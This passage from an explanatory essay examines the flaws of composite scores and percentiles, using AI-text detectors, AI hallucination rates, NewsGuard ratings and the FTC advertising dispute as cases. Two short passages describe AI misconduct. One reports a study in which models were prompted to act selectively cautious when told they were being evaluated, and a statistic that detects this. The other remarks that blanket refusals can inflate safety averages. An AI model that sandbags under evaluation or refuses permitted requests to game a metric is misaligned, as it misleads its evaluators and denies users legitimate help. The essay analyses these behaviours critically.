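Even the percentage of points means little on its own. In *Reporting Scores and Other Results*, a handbook chapter on test reports, Zenisky, O'Donnell and Hambleton (2025) quote Hambleton's earlier warning that nobody can understand a percent score without knowing what content it covers and how the testers chose the questions. The article's 49% is a share of the points for ten features that software can measure easily. If the makers added an eleventh detector and it found nothing, the same article would get 45%.

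### How LIWC computes a percentile

LIWC prints percentages and percentiles side by side in the same format. A score of 4.20 for positive emotion means that 4.2% of a blog post's words express positive emotion, but a score of 42 for Authenticity, which LIWC derives from several kinds of words, is a percentile.

To get that percentile, LIWC first combines the word categories into a raw score x. It turns this into a z-score, using a comparison average m and standard deviation s, and looks up the share of a normal curve, or bell curve, that lies below it:

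percentile = 100 × Φ((x − m) / s)

The published values run from 1 to 99. Equal steps in the raw score become very unequal steps in the percentile:

| Raw score, in standard deviations above average | Percentile | Gain from the previous half step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | |
| 0.5 | 69.1 | 19.1 |
| 1.0 | 84.1 | 15.0 |
| 1.5 | 93.3 | 9.2 |
| 2.0 | 97.7 | 4.4 |
| 2.5 | 99.4 | 1.7 |

Suppose two politicians start to speak more spontaneously and their raw scores rise by half a standard deviation. One politician's percentile score goes from 50 to 69, which looks like a large change, while the other's goes from 97.7 to 99, which is barely noticeable. Scores are capped at 99, so every text more than about 2.3 standard deviations above average gets the same score.

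Averaging percentiles adds to the distortion. If one politician's two speeches are at the 50th and 99th percentiles, the average percentile is 74.5. The raw scores are 0 and 2.33 standard deviations above average, so their midpoint is 1.16, which corresponds to the 88th percentile. Seton Testing's *Quick Reference Guide to Score Types* (2020), which covers school tests, says users can average *normal curve equivalents* but not percentile ranks. A normal curve equivalent is 50 plus 21.06 times the number of standard deviations above average, so equal steps in the raw score stay equal.

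The lookup also assumes that raw scores follow a bell curve. If they instead follow an exponential distribution, with most texts scoring near the bottom and a few very high, the lowest possible score is only one standard deviation below the average. The lookup then places that score at the 16th percentile, although no text scores lower. It places a text with the average score at the 50th percentile, although 63% of texts score lower.

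Scores for short texts can also look more precise than they are. *Text Analysis using custom dictionaries*, the documentation of a program that runs LIWC from the programming language Python, includes the output for a single 19-word sentence about choosing "hope over fear". The sentence scores 99 for Clout, LIWC's measure of confidence and social status, and 19.27 for Authenticity. Changing one word in a text this short can move a category by more than five percentage points, so the two decimal places are meaningless. LIWC's makers caution that the summary measures need a certain amount of text, and the program returns no value for a text such as the single word "Stop", but this sentence was evidently long enough to be scored.

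### Ranks that move while the score stands still

A percentile rank depends on the reference group as well as the case. Prepared speeches, for instance, tend to score low on Authenticity. Suppose one scores half a standard deviation below the average of a mixed collection, which places it at the 31st percentile. If speeches average one standard deviation lower than the mixed collection and have the same spread, the same speech is at the 69th percentile among speeches. A reader might call the speaker guarded based on the first figure and unusually frank based on the second.

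A site's rank can also change over time, even if its journalism and score do not. Suppose a news site has a score of 70 and 400 of the 1,000 sites in a database score lower, so it is at the 40th percentile. The rating service then adds 1,000 sites, of which 700 score below 70. The site now outranks 1,100 of 2,000 sites and is at the 55th percentile. NewsGuard, for example, has added weaker sites to its database, which lowered its average score.

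Ties matter too when a scoring system has few possible totals. Some definitions of percentile rank, including Seton Testing's, count the cases that tie with the one being ranked as well as those below it. If 500 of 1,000 sites score below 75 and another 100 score exactly 75, a site with 75 is at the 60th percentile if ties count and the 50th if they don't.

### Why the 90th percentile is not a 90% chance

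The most tempting misreading of a percentile is probably to treat it as a probability. If 200 of 10,000 texts (2%) are manipulative, then at most 200 of the 1,000 texts in the top tenth by score, or 20%, can be manipulative, even if the score ranks texts perfectly.

More generally, the share of manipulative texts in any top group can't exceed the base rate divided by the fraction of all texts in that group. Real detectors fall well short of that limit. The next table uses the detectors from the earlier examples, each with a separation of 0.5.

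| Score | Manipulative texts among the top 1,000 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 | 20% |
| Ten independent detectors | 119 | 12% |
| Ten detectors correlated at 0.3 | 63 | 6% |
| Random numbers | 20 | 2% |

These shares are averages over the top tenth. A text exactly at the 90th percentile has a lower chance of being manipulative, about 4% with the ten correlated detectors. With the perfect score, its chance is zero, because all 200 manipulative texts are above the 98th percentile.

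The rank still carries some information. With the correlated detectors, a text from the top tenth is about three times as likely to be manipulative as one picked at random. That is a good reason to start with the top tenth if somebody has time to check only that much of the collection, but it isn't enough to call the authors manipulative.

### What studies of readers have found

People who work in school testing have decades of experience with readers who misunderstand scores. Zenisky and colleagues treat those misunderstandings as a question of validity, and say that the interpretations users actually make should be a major part of the evidence for a test. Evidence for the right interpretation does little good if the report leads readers to the wrong one. By that standard, makers who validate a manipulation score as a ranking have not validated it for readers who take it as a probability.

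People who explain test results to parents know that percentiles get confused with percentages. Seton Testing warns users not to mix up percentile ranks and percent-correct scores, and Duke Gifted Letter, a newsletter about gifted children, lists this as a common confusion. In the newsletter's example, a score of 70% correct might be at the 40th percentile on an easy test and the 90th on a hard one. Both are practical warnings, and neither gives a figure for how often readers make the mistake.

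Even professional users can misunderstand the statistics in a report. Hambleton and Slater (1997), in *Are NAEP Executive Summary Reports Understandable to Policy Makers and Educators?*, asked 59 policy makers and educators to interpret a summary of results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main national test of American schoolchildren. Both groups had considerable difficulty, which Hambleton and Slater attributed to little experience with the test and a limited understanding of statistics. According to the National Academies' *Designing Reports of District-Level and Market-Basket NAEP Results*, 42% of those interviewed did not understand "statistically significant", and about a third did not understand the symbols < and >, which marked reliable changes in average scores. The same report warns that readers may not understand percentiles either, but gives no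 data on this.

Readers misread scores partly because of their training and partly because of how the scores are presented. Goodman and Hambleton's 2004 review of student score reports found several recurring problems in how the reports presented results, according to *How are subscores reported*. In *Alternative Displays for Communicating NAEP Results*, Wainer, Hambleton and Meara (1999) redesigned five tables and charts from a national reading report. They made two versions of a survey for education policymakers, each with a random mix of old and new displays. On average, the policymakers answered questions about the redesigned displays faster and more accurately, and the advantage was larger for harder questions. The underlying data were the same, so the improvement came from the presentation.

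The best evidence on how people read a bare percentage comes from weather forecasts. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, surveyed 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York in autumn 2002. They asked which of three statements best described a forecast of a 30% chance of rain:

- It will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region.
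- It will rain tomorrow for 30% of the time.
- It will rain on 30% of the days like tomorrow.

Meteorologists mean the last one. Two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did. In all four European cities, the most popular choice was "30% of the time", and people most often picked the correct statement as the *least* appropriate. Some people in New York and Berlin explained the forecast in their own words as meaning that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

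Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute confusion about percentages to a missing reference class, the set of events a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who told patients they had a 30–50% chance of sexual problems with the antidepressant Prozac. He meant three to five of every ten patients had such problems, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

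People who had lived with probability forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose the correct statement (a correlation of 0.2). Institutions that publish forecasts can add to the confusion. In 2002 the Dutch weather institute's website explained that a higher percentage meant the meteorologist was more certain, but then translated 30–70% as rain "in some places". Susan Joslyn, a psychologist, was still describing the same misreadings in 2009, in the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts*.

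Misreading the forecast made little difference to what people did. On average, those who understood it correctly would take an umbrella on a one-hour errand when the chance of rain reached 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 50.6% for those who thought it referred to area. But an instructor who misreads a percentage about a student's essay can do much more harm than someone who misreads a rain forecast.

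### "98% AI-generated"

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, imagines an instructor who pastes a biology student's essay into an AI-text detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". Most readers will take this as a 98% chance that AI wrote the essay, but Schnell writes that it could instead be a model's internal score on a new scale, a percentile within some collection, an estimate of the share of AI-like sentences, or a measure of similarity. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, defines its percentage as the share of the qualifying prose that its model attributes to AI. A Turnitin figure of 40% therefore means that the model attributes 40% of that prose to AI, not that the student is probably innocent.

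Even a percentage that is a true probability is correct only for a particular base rate. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts can give wrong probabilities in a class where AI-written essays are much rarer or more common. Suppose the 98% comes from such a detector. It means odds of 49 to 1, and because the calibration texts were evenly mixed, those odds reflect only the evidence from the essay itself. In a class where one essay in 20 is AI-written, the odds before reading the essay are 1 to 19. The evidence multiplies them by 49, which gives 49 to 19, or a probability of 72%. If only one essay in 100 is AI-written, the probability is 33%.

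Schnell also recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven popular detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. No AI had written any of them, but the detectors flagged 61.3% on average as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. The detectors had responded to predictable wording, which is common in AI text and in careful writing by people using a second language. This shared error would have badly misled an instructor who took seven matching verdicts as seven independent confirmations.

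Those detectors are now old, and the result does not apply to every setting. Jiang and colleagues, whom Schnell also discusses, built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam. These detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. A percentage from such a detector could deserve far more trust than the same percentage from a general one, but an instructor would see the same number on the screen.

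Readers usually have no way to check the figure. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) explains that a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source, while an AI detector returns only a verdict and a probability score, which people often take for the model's degree of certainty. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) argues that a bare number also makes mistakes harder to forgive. For example, users might be more understanding of a detector that classifies the US Constitution as AI-written if the output also explained that the text was familiar to the model, since an AI could have memorised such a famous document. The paper's own detector, TELL, points to specific evidence in the text and leaves the judgement to the reader. Schnell makes a mathematical argument and does not test how instructors read the 98%, so the comparison with rain forecasts is the best available guide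 to how many would misread it.

### A percentage with a missing denominator

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, published a 59% "hallucination rate" for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). A reader who sees only the number will probably conclude that more than half of the model's answers are false.

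On the firm's AA-Omniscience test, the model guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The share of *all* questions it got wrong depends on how many it answered correctly. If it answered 80 out of 100 correctly, it guessed wrongly on 59% of the other 20, or about 12. If it answered 40 correctly, it guessed wrongly on about 35.

Because of this denominator, the rate can rise while the model gets better:

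| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25% |
| Newer version | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% | 12% |

The newer version gives fewer than half as many wrong answers, so a buyer who cares about wrong answers should prefer it, even though its published hallucination rate is ten points higher.

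Artificial Analysis has a good reason for its choice. A model can make fewer errors by knowing more, so an error rate over all questions would mix its knowledge with its willingness to admit ignorance. The firm's rate isolates that willingness, which matters to anyone who asks about subjects at the edge of what the model knows. In its October results, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A label such as "guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer" would have kept the meaning and the denominator.

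### NewsGuard's change from colours to numbers

For several years, NewsGuard's browser extension put a green shield beside websites that scored 60 or higher and a red one beside sites that scored lower. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced that the extension would show the score out of 100 instead. The company explained that two colours hid the difference between a site with 65 points and one with 95, and that some people might have read red as an order to stop, when the guidance for those sites was to proceed with caution. The criteria and scoring stayed the same, and advertisers could still use 60 as a cutoff.

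The number removes one distortion. When a site slipped from 60 to 59.5, its shield used to turn from green to red, and now the reader sees a change of half a point. But NewsGuard also calls the number a "percentage score" and writes its bands as percentages, such as 75%–99% for "Generally Credible", which invites the readings that people gave to the rain forecast. Someone who sees "80%" might suppose that:

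- four in five of the site's articles are accurate;
- the article on the screen has an 80% chance of being true;
- the site is better than 80% of news sites;
- 80% of experts trust it.

A site that scores 80 has failed criteria worth 20 points. Under NewsGuard's current weights, seven combinations of criteria add up to 20, and one of them is not correcting errors together with not labelling advertising. None of the seven includes the criterion on false content, which is worth 22 points by itself. A site that scores 78 must have failed that criterion and passed all the others, because no other combination adds up to 22. The two sites' scores differ by only two points, and both sites get the label "Generally Credible".

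Readers may also read the number as if it were a school mark. When researchers mocked up a report that gave national test results as percent correct, eighth-graders needed only 55% to count as "proficient". According to the National Academies, people at a workshop on the mock-up were mainly concerned about figures like this. On many school tests, 55% is close to a fail. Readers could likewise take a NewsGuard score of 60 for a bare pass or worse, although NewsGuard labels it "Credible with Exceptions".

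A randomised experiment provides unusually good evidence on whether the old shields changed what people read. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues studied American adults in the summer of 2020. They paid a random group to install the extension at the start of a survey, then surveyed 3,337 people again a few weeks later. They also had records of the websites that 968 of them visited.

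On average, the extension's shields had no measurable effect on how many reliable or unreliable sites people visited, their trust in the media, or their ability to recognise false claims about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. The estimated effects on browsing were all smaller than 0.08 standard deviations, and the study was large enough to detect an effect just above that size.

There was little room for improvement, though. Before the experiment, the news people read already had an average NewsGuard score of 87.6, and more than 65% of people had not visited a single unreliable site. Many also had few chances to see the shields in search results, since the median person spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. The experiment tested colours, so it can't show whether the number that replaced them would work better or worse.

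The only sign of an effect was among the tenth of people with the worst news diets at the start. The average score of what they read rose by 5.4% while the extension worked, and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it became a paid service and the free shields lost their colours. The researchers suggest that these people may have learned which sites to avoid. But they looked at this group only after finding no overall effect, and it included fewer than 100 of the 968 people, split between those with the extension and those without.

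## What a single score does in use, and what could replace it

NewsGuard's shields had little effect on ordinary readers. Advertisers, by contrast, apply a score to thousands of websites at once and never look at most of them.

### The case for one number

According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed against the US Federal Trade Commission, an average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites. Checking each one for a minute would take a buyer 733 hours, or about 18 working weeks. The buyer therefore needs a rule that turns several findings about each site into a yes or a no, and will improvise one if nobody supplies it.

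People also tend to skip the components when they have them. *Location, Location, Location* (Graham and Jeffery, 2011) tracked the eyes of shoppers as they viewed food packages on a screen. A third of the shoppers said they almost always looked at the calories on a nutrition label, but only 9% did so for almost all the products in the study. About 1% looked that often at any other component.

The best argument for fixed rules comes from psychology. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with a fixed formula as ways of combining information to predict outcomes such as success in training. The formula did at least as well in all but one.

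In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) examined 136 studies comparing expert judgement with mechanical rules in health and behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better than the experts in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%. The pattern held regardless of the experts' experience. One likely reason for the rules' advantage is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. This is true even of crude formulas with equal weights.

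These studies compare ways of combining evidence, and don't show that software is better than people at noticing it. NewsGuard's method, in which analysts judge nine criteria and a formula adds them up, therefore fits the findings better than the AI Safety Index's, in which reviewers also combine the evidence in their heads.

Meehl allowed for one kind of exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should overrule the formula. The AI Safety Index reviewers had a similar reason to mark xAI down for the images that Grok produced. But experts who may overrule a formula whenever they like tend to find too many exceptions, and lose the advantage of having a formula.

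All of this evidence depends on an outcome that researchers could look up later, such as whether a patient relapsed. Lie-detection experiments have such an outcome, and in them the combined cues did beat unaided judges. Nobody has a comparable record of which news sites are honest or which AI models are safe. Without one, the makers of a score can still claim consistency, but they can't show that their rule is more accurate than a careful expert. They can also use a formula to combine the signals without publishing only the total.

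### When the score becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once officials use them for control. Donald Campbell, co-inventor of the method for testing convergent and discriminant validity, made a similar argument in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was teaching that aims only at raising test scores.

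The publisher of the water-bill article could easily lower the article's score from 49 to 39, and remove the label "some signs of manipulation", by adding a byline, real or invented. Bylines were informative, if at all, because careful publishers tended to include them, but careless publishers will add them too once the checker rewards them. An AI developer can similarly improve some safety averages by making a model refuse more requests of every kind.

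A change made for the sake of a score can still be an improvement. Many publishers change something after NewsGuard contacts them about a likely failure. MediaPost's *500 Websites Improved Trust Practices Through Rating Process* gives NewsGuard's early count of more than 500 such sites. The 2026 complaint puts the number at more than 2,000, or about 16% of the 12,765 websites rated by then.

The counts need careful interpretation because they come from NewsGuard and a single owner can control many sites. The early figure included hundreds of local sites belonging to GateHouse Media, a newspaper chain with 460 digital news brands, so one company's decision may account for most of it. GateHouse changed how it labelled sponsored content and updated its ownership information. Under NewsGuard's current weights, a site that had failed the criteria for both would gain 15 points, enough to move from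 60 ("Credible with Exceptions") to 75 ("Generally Credible").

GateHouse's readers were better off, since they could now see who owned the paper and which articles were advertisements. That disclosure is what NewsGuard wants from its disclosure criteria. But neither change made the reporting more accurate, so the 15 points would mislead anyone who uses the total to predict accuracy.

Several checks could separate improvement from box-ticking:

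- Fact-checkers could examine a random sample of each site's stories from before and after the rating, without knowing which were which. They should do the same for similar sites that NewsGuard had not yet rated, because the whole industry may be changing.
- NewsGuard could publish how many of the 2,000 sites improved on each criterion. Gains on false content and responsible reporting would mean more than gains on author names, which cost a publisher almost nothing.
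- Researchers could look for changes that just satisfy a rule. A site that went from no corrections to exactly one a year, the usual minimum, has probably learned the rule.

Testers of AI models can look for a similar pattern in the answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a system prompt to tell models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. Some versions were selective, applying the instruction only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. Models given these versions pass hard questions and fail easy ones. A statistic based on how improbable this pattern is detected at least 80% of the selective cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

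The statistic is much less useful when a model becomes more cautious on every question, because it then looks like a naturally strict model. To detect the change, an auditor needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. Both findings come from models that researchers instructed to behave this way, and a model that learned the behavior in training might hide it better.

### The dispute over ratings in advertising

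Many advertising agencies keep lists of sites to use or avoid when buying space for their clients. The aim, which they call *brand safety*, is to keep a client's advertisements from appearing beside content that would embarrass the client. Source ratings are one input to these lists. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against three agencies, the agency group Interpublic told its rivals in early 2022 that it was using NewsGuard to avoid any news source with a red rating, and its competitor Publicis said that its teams could apply NewsGuard's ratings through a global exclusion list.

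The FTC, which enforces American competition law, alleges that the six largest advertising agency groups stopped competing on brand safety and agreed on common standards through two industry bodies. The six groups handled about 52% of US media spending in 2023. In 2022 one of the industry bodies added "misinformation" to its list of content unfit for any advertising. The FTC argues that competition would have given clients better and cheaper tools, and that conservative publishers lost revenue.

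Some of the evidence is awkward for the agencies, such as an organiser's email to all six groups quoting a line from the film *Fight Club* about never talking about Fight Club. An agreement between competitors can break the law however good the ratings are, and it also makes any mistake in a rating more harmful. A site misjudged by one agency's own method still has other buyers, but if all the agencies exclude sites below 60 on the same scale, a drop from 60 to 59.5 can cut a site off from most large buyers at once. However, the complaint quotes only two agencies on how they used NewsGuard, and all the agencies settled, so no trial has tested the allegations.

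The restrictions on ratings began with Omnicom's bid to buy Interpublic, which the FTC allowed in September 2025 on conditions that run for ten years. The first draft of the conditions dealt with publishers' political viewpoints, and the final version appeared to go further, according to MediaPost's *FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, "political or ideological viewpoints" include views about "the veracity of news reporting", and the restrictions also cover journalistic standards that a third party has set.

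The order bans agreements with third parties to steer advertising on these grounds. It also bars Omnicom's media-buying businesses from relying on such lists even when they act alone, unless a particular client has expressly asked for one. Fraudulent content is exempt. The second ban goes well beyond stopping collusion. The FTC says it wants agencies to compete on brand safety, but an agency under this order can't compete by offering a better list of accurate news sites as its default.

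NewsGuard sued in February 2026, after the FTC had also demanded nearly all of the company's records since its founding, including reporters' notes and customers' names. NewsGuard argues that its ratings are journalism, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government interference. It says the FTC is punishing it because the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks the ratings are biased against conservatives. It cites Ferguson's November 2024 post accusing it of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" and his later remark that regulators "can cost you a lot of money". It also says that Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster with a low rating, lobbied for the merger condition.

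NewsGuard also says that Fox News outscores the left-leaning MSNBC, and that its own share of the market for brand-safety tools is less than 0.1%. The Fox News comparison is weak evidence, since a few pairs of sites can't settle whether a database of thousands is biased. The small market share makes it hard to see NewsGuard as the cause of an industry-wide boycott, although a small supplier can still provide the list that large buyers share.

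Ferguson replied in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of such demands in an investigation of advertising boycotts, so its speech could not have been the reason for the demand. He described his earlier statements as ordinary remarks about enforcement priorities. He also pointed out that NewsGuard had not changed anything it published in the nine months since the demand. NewsGuard says its legal costs were nearly 30% of its brand-safety revenue, which Ferguson treats as a normal cost of being investigated.

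The FTC sued Dentsu, WPP and Publicis on 15 April 2026 and settled with them on terms it called materially identical to Omnicom's. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records the next day, saying the settlements had made them unnecessary. NewsGuard answered that the settlements had made matters worse, because more agencies now faced the same restriction. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to temporarily block the FTC's actions because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. Her ruling does not decide whether the FTC broke the law.

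Havas later accepted a similar order, so all six large agency groups are now under one. NewsGuard's appeal reached a federal appeals court in Washington on 6 October 2026. Its lawyer argued that the First Amendment restrains the government and protects private speakers, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges asked him what harm the company had suffered. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

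### Opinion or measurement

NewsGuard's legal defence depends on its ratings being judgements, and it had already won a case on that ground. Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low rating, sued it for defamation in 2023, and a federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2025. NewsGuard says the court ruled that its ratings of the site were protected editorial opinion. Lauria (2025), the site's editor, writes in *Consortium News’ Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* that the judge found no proof that NewsGuard had made false statements.

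The site complained, as quoted in Reason, that NewsGuard disputed five commentaries but put its label on more than 20,000 articles and videos. Whether this is a good objection depends on whether the rating is a measurement or an opinion. If it measures how much of the site is false, the five items would be informative only if NewsGuard had drawn them at random. Five false articles in a random sample of five would imply, with 95% confidence, that at least 55% of the site's articles were false. If an analyst went looking for the worst articles, the same result shows only that those five, about 0.025% of the site, are false. If the rating is an opinion about whether the site puts readers at risk of being seriously misled, five bad articles on an important subject could be enough to justify it.

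A trust score offered as an opinion needs accurate facts behind it, published reasons and a named person who will answer for it. NewsGuard's Nutrition Labels meet most of these requirements. Such a score doesn't need an error rate, and readers who disagree with the weights can ignore it. But if the score is an opinion, researchers shouldn't treat a politician's links to sites scoring below 60 as a count of misinformation.

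A measurement needs a sampling rule, a check of whether two analysts working separately reach the same result, and evidence that scores correlate with something outside the rating. NewsGuard markets its ratings to researchers as data, so the ratings should meet these requirements when used that way, even if courts protect them as opinion. NewsGuard could start by having two analysts independently rate the same few hundred sites and publishing how often they agree on each criterion. They would probably agree often on ownership disclosure, which is nearly a matter of fact, and less often on responsible reporting.

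The FTC's order in effect treats ratings as opinions because it classes judgements of veracity as viewpoints, which helps NewsGuard's constitutional argument. The FTC's best answer is that it regulates what advertising agencies do with the ratings and leaves NewsGuard free to publish them.

### Five other ways to report the water-bill article

The makers of the article checker could replace the 49 with any of these:

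| Format | Result for the water-bill article | What the makers need |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Missing sources 100, loaded wording 53, punctuation and spelling 26 | Evidence that the groups measure different things |
| Veto | 49, unless someone confirms a grave failure | A short list of grave failures, and people to confirm them |
| Probability with an interval | About 10 in 100 similar articles are manipulative (plausible range 6 to 17) | A large set of articles that experts have labelled |
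| Range of ranks | Second or third among four articles | The sub-scores and a simple program |
| Score for one decision | Worth a fact-check, but no public warning | The probability, and the costs of each kind of mistake |

A **profile** reports groups of signals separately. The missing byline and links form one group. The headline, emotional words and opinion words average 0.53, and the other five detectors average 0.26. A reader can see that the two missing items supplied 20 of the article's 49 points, and that its wording is only moderately loaded.

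For AI models, a profile need not take much more testing than a total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered their three abilities with three tests of 25 questions each, under 2% of the full set. But a profile leaves readers to decide how much each part matters. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues found in *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007) that people comparing hospitals understood more and chose better when they saw less information, especially if they had weak number skills. A short profile is therefore better than a long one, and for many readers a total may be better than either.

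Suppose the article quotes an engineer who never spoke to the writer. None of the ten detectors checks for this. If the makers add an eleventh that does, and weight all eleven equally, the score rises only to 5.9 / 11, or 54, and the label stays the same, whereas a veto would change it.

The danger of a veto is false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles contain an invented quotation, and that the detector catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the other 9,900. It then flags 288 articles, of which 31% contain an invented quotation. Someone must therefore phone the person quoted to check before the veto applies. Readers can understand a veto as easily as any label. The closest evidence on its effect is the experiment with NewsGuard's shields, which had discouraging results.

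**A calibrated probability.** The article's 10% comes from only 120 labelled articles, so a standard 95% interval runs from 6% to 17%. With 1,200 articles, it would narrow to between 8% and 12%. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for mistakes the experts share or differences between the stored articles and new ones.

This format has the best evidence from readers, although that evidence comes from weather forecasts. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide each night whether to pay to salt icy roads. People who also saw how uncertain the temperature forecast was made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and trusted the forecast more. Unlike someone reading a single news article, they had a clear decision with known costs and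 saw many forecasts. Naming the reference class, as in "10 in 100 similar articles", should at least prevent some misreadings of bare percentages.

**A range of ranks.** Compare the article with three others, using the same groups:

| Article | Missing sources | Loaded wording | Punctuation and spelling | Checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle-cure hoax | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| Tenant's post about a flooded flat | 50 | 60 | 90 | 73 |
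| Water-bill article | 100 | 53 | 26 | 49 |
| News-agency report | 0 | 20 | 5 | 9 |

The hoax ranks as the most manipulative text and the agency report as the least under any weights. The tenant's post scores 24 points above the water-bill article, but that gap depends on the checker giving half of its weight to punctuation and spelling, which it does only because five of the ten detectors belong to that group. With random weights for the three groups, the water-bill article scores as more manipulative than the post in just under 40% of draws.

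A range of ranks needs no labelled articles, so any maker could already publish one. It shows ties where the old score gave an order, which will frustrate readers who have to choose. It also tests only how much the ranks depend on the weights. If all three groups of signals respond to informality, the ranks can stay the same under different weights and still be wrong. There is little direct evidence on whether readers decide better with ranges of ranks.

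**A score for one decision.** Suppose an editor must decide whether to send the article to a fact-checker. A check takes 5 units of money or time, and publishing a manipulative article does 100 units of harm, so the check is worthwhile if the probability of manipulation is above 5%. Since the whole interval from 6% to 17% is above that, the editor should order the check without waiting for a better estimate.

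A website deciding whether to put a public warning on the article has different harms and benefits to weigh. If a false accusation does 300 units of harm and a deserved warning prevents 100, the website should post the warning only if the probability that it is deserved exceeds 75%. At 75%, the expected harm prevented (0.75 × 100) equals the expected harm done (0.25 × 300). The same article should get a fact-check but no warning, so no single cut-off on the 0–100 scale could be right for both decisions.

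Makers of a score for a specific use have to find out who will use it and what consequences that person's mistakes have, then repeat the work for each new use. Users can no longer apply the same number to different purposes. The studies that Meehl and Grove reviewed all had a stated prediction and an outcome to check, so they support a score for a specific use better than a general one. They show that the rule predicts well, but they don't show that people follow it.

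Even advertisers would need different scores from one another. The FTC gives the example of an airline that doesn't want its advertisements beside news of a plane crash, whether or not the report is true, while a clothing company might not mind. Under the merger order, Omnicom can still build a list for a client that expressly asks for one, including a list based on NewsGuard's ratings, but it may not offer that list to another client.
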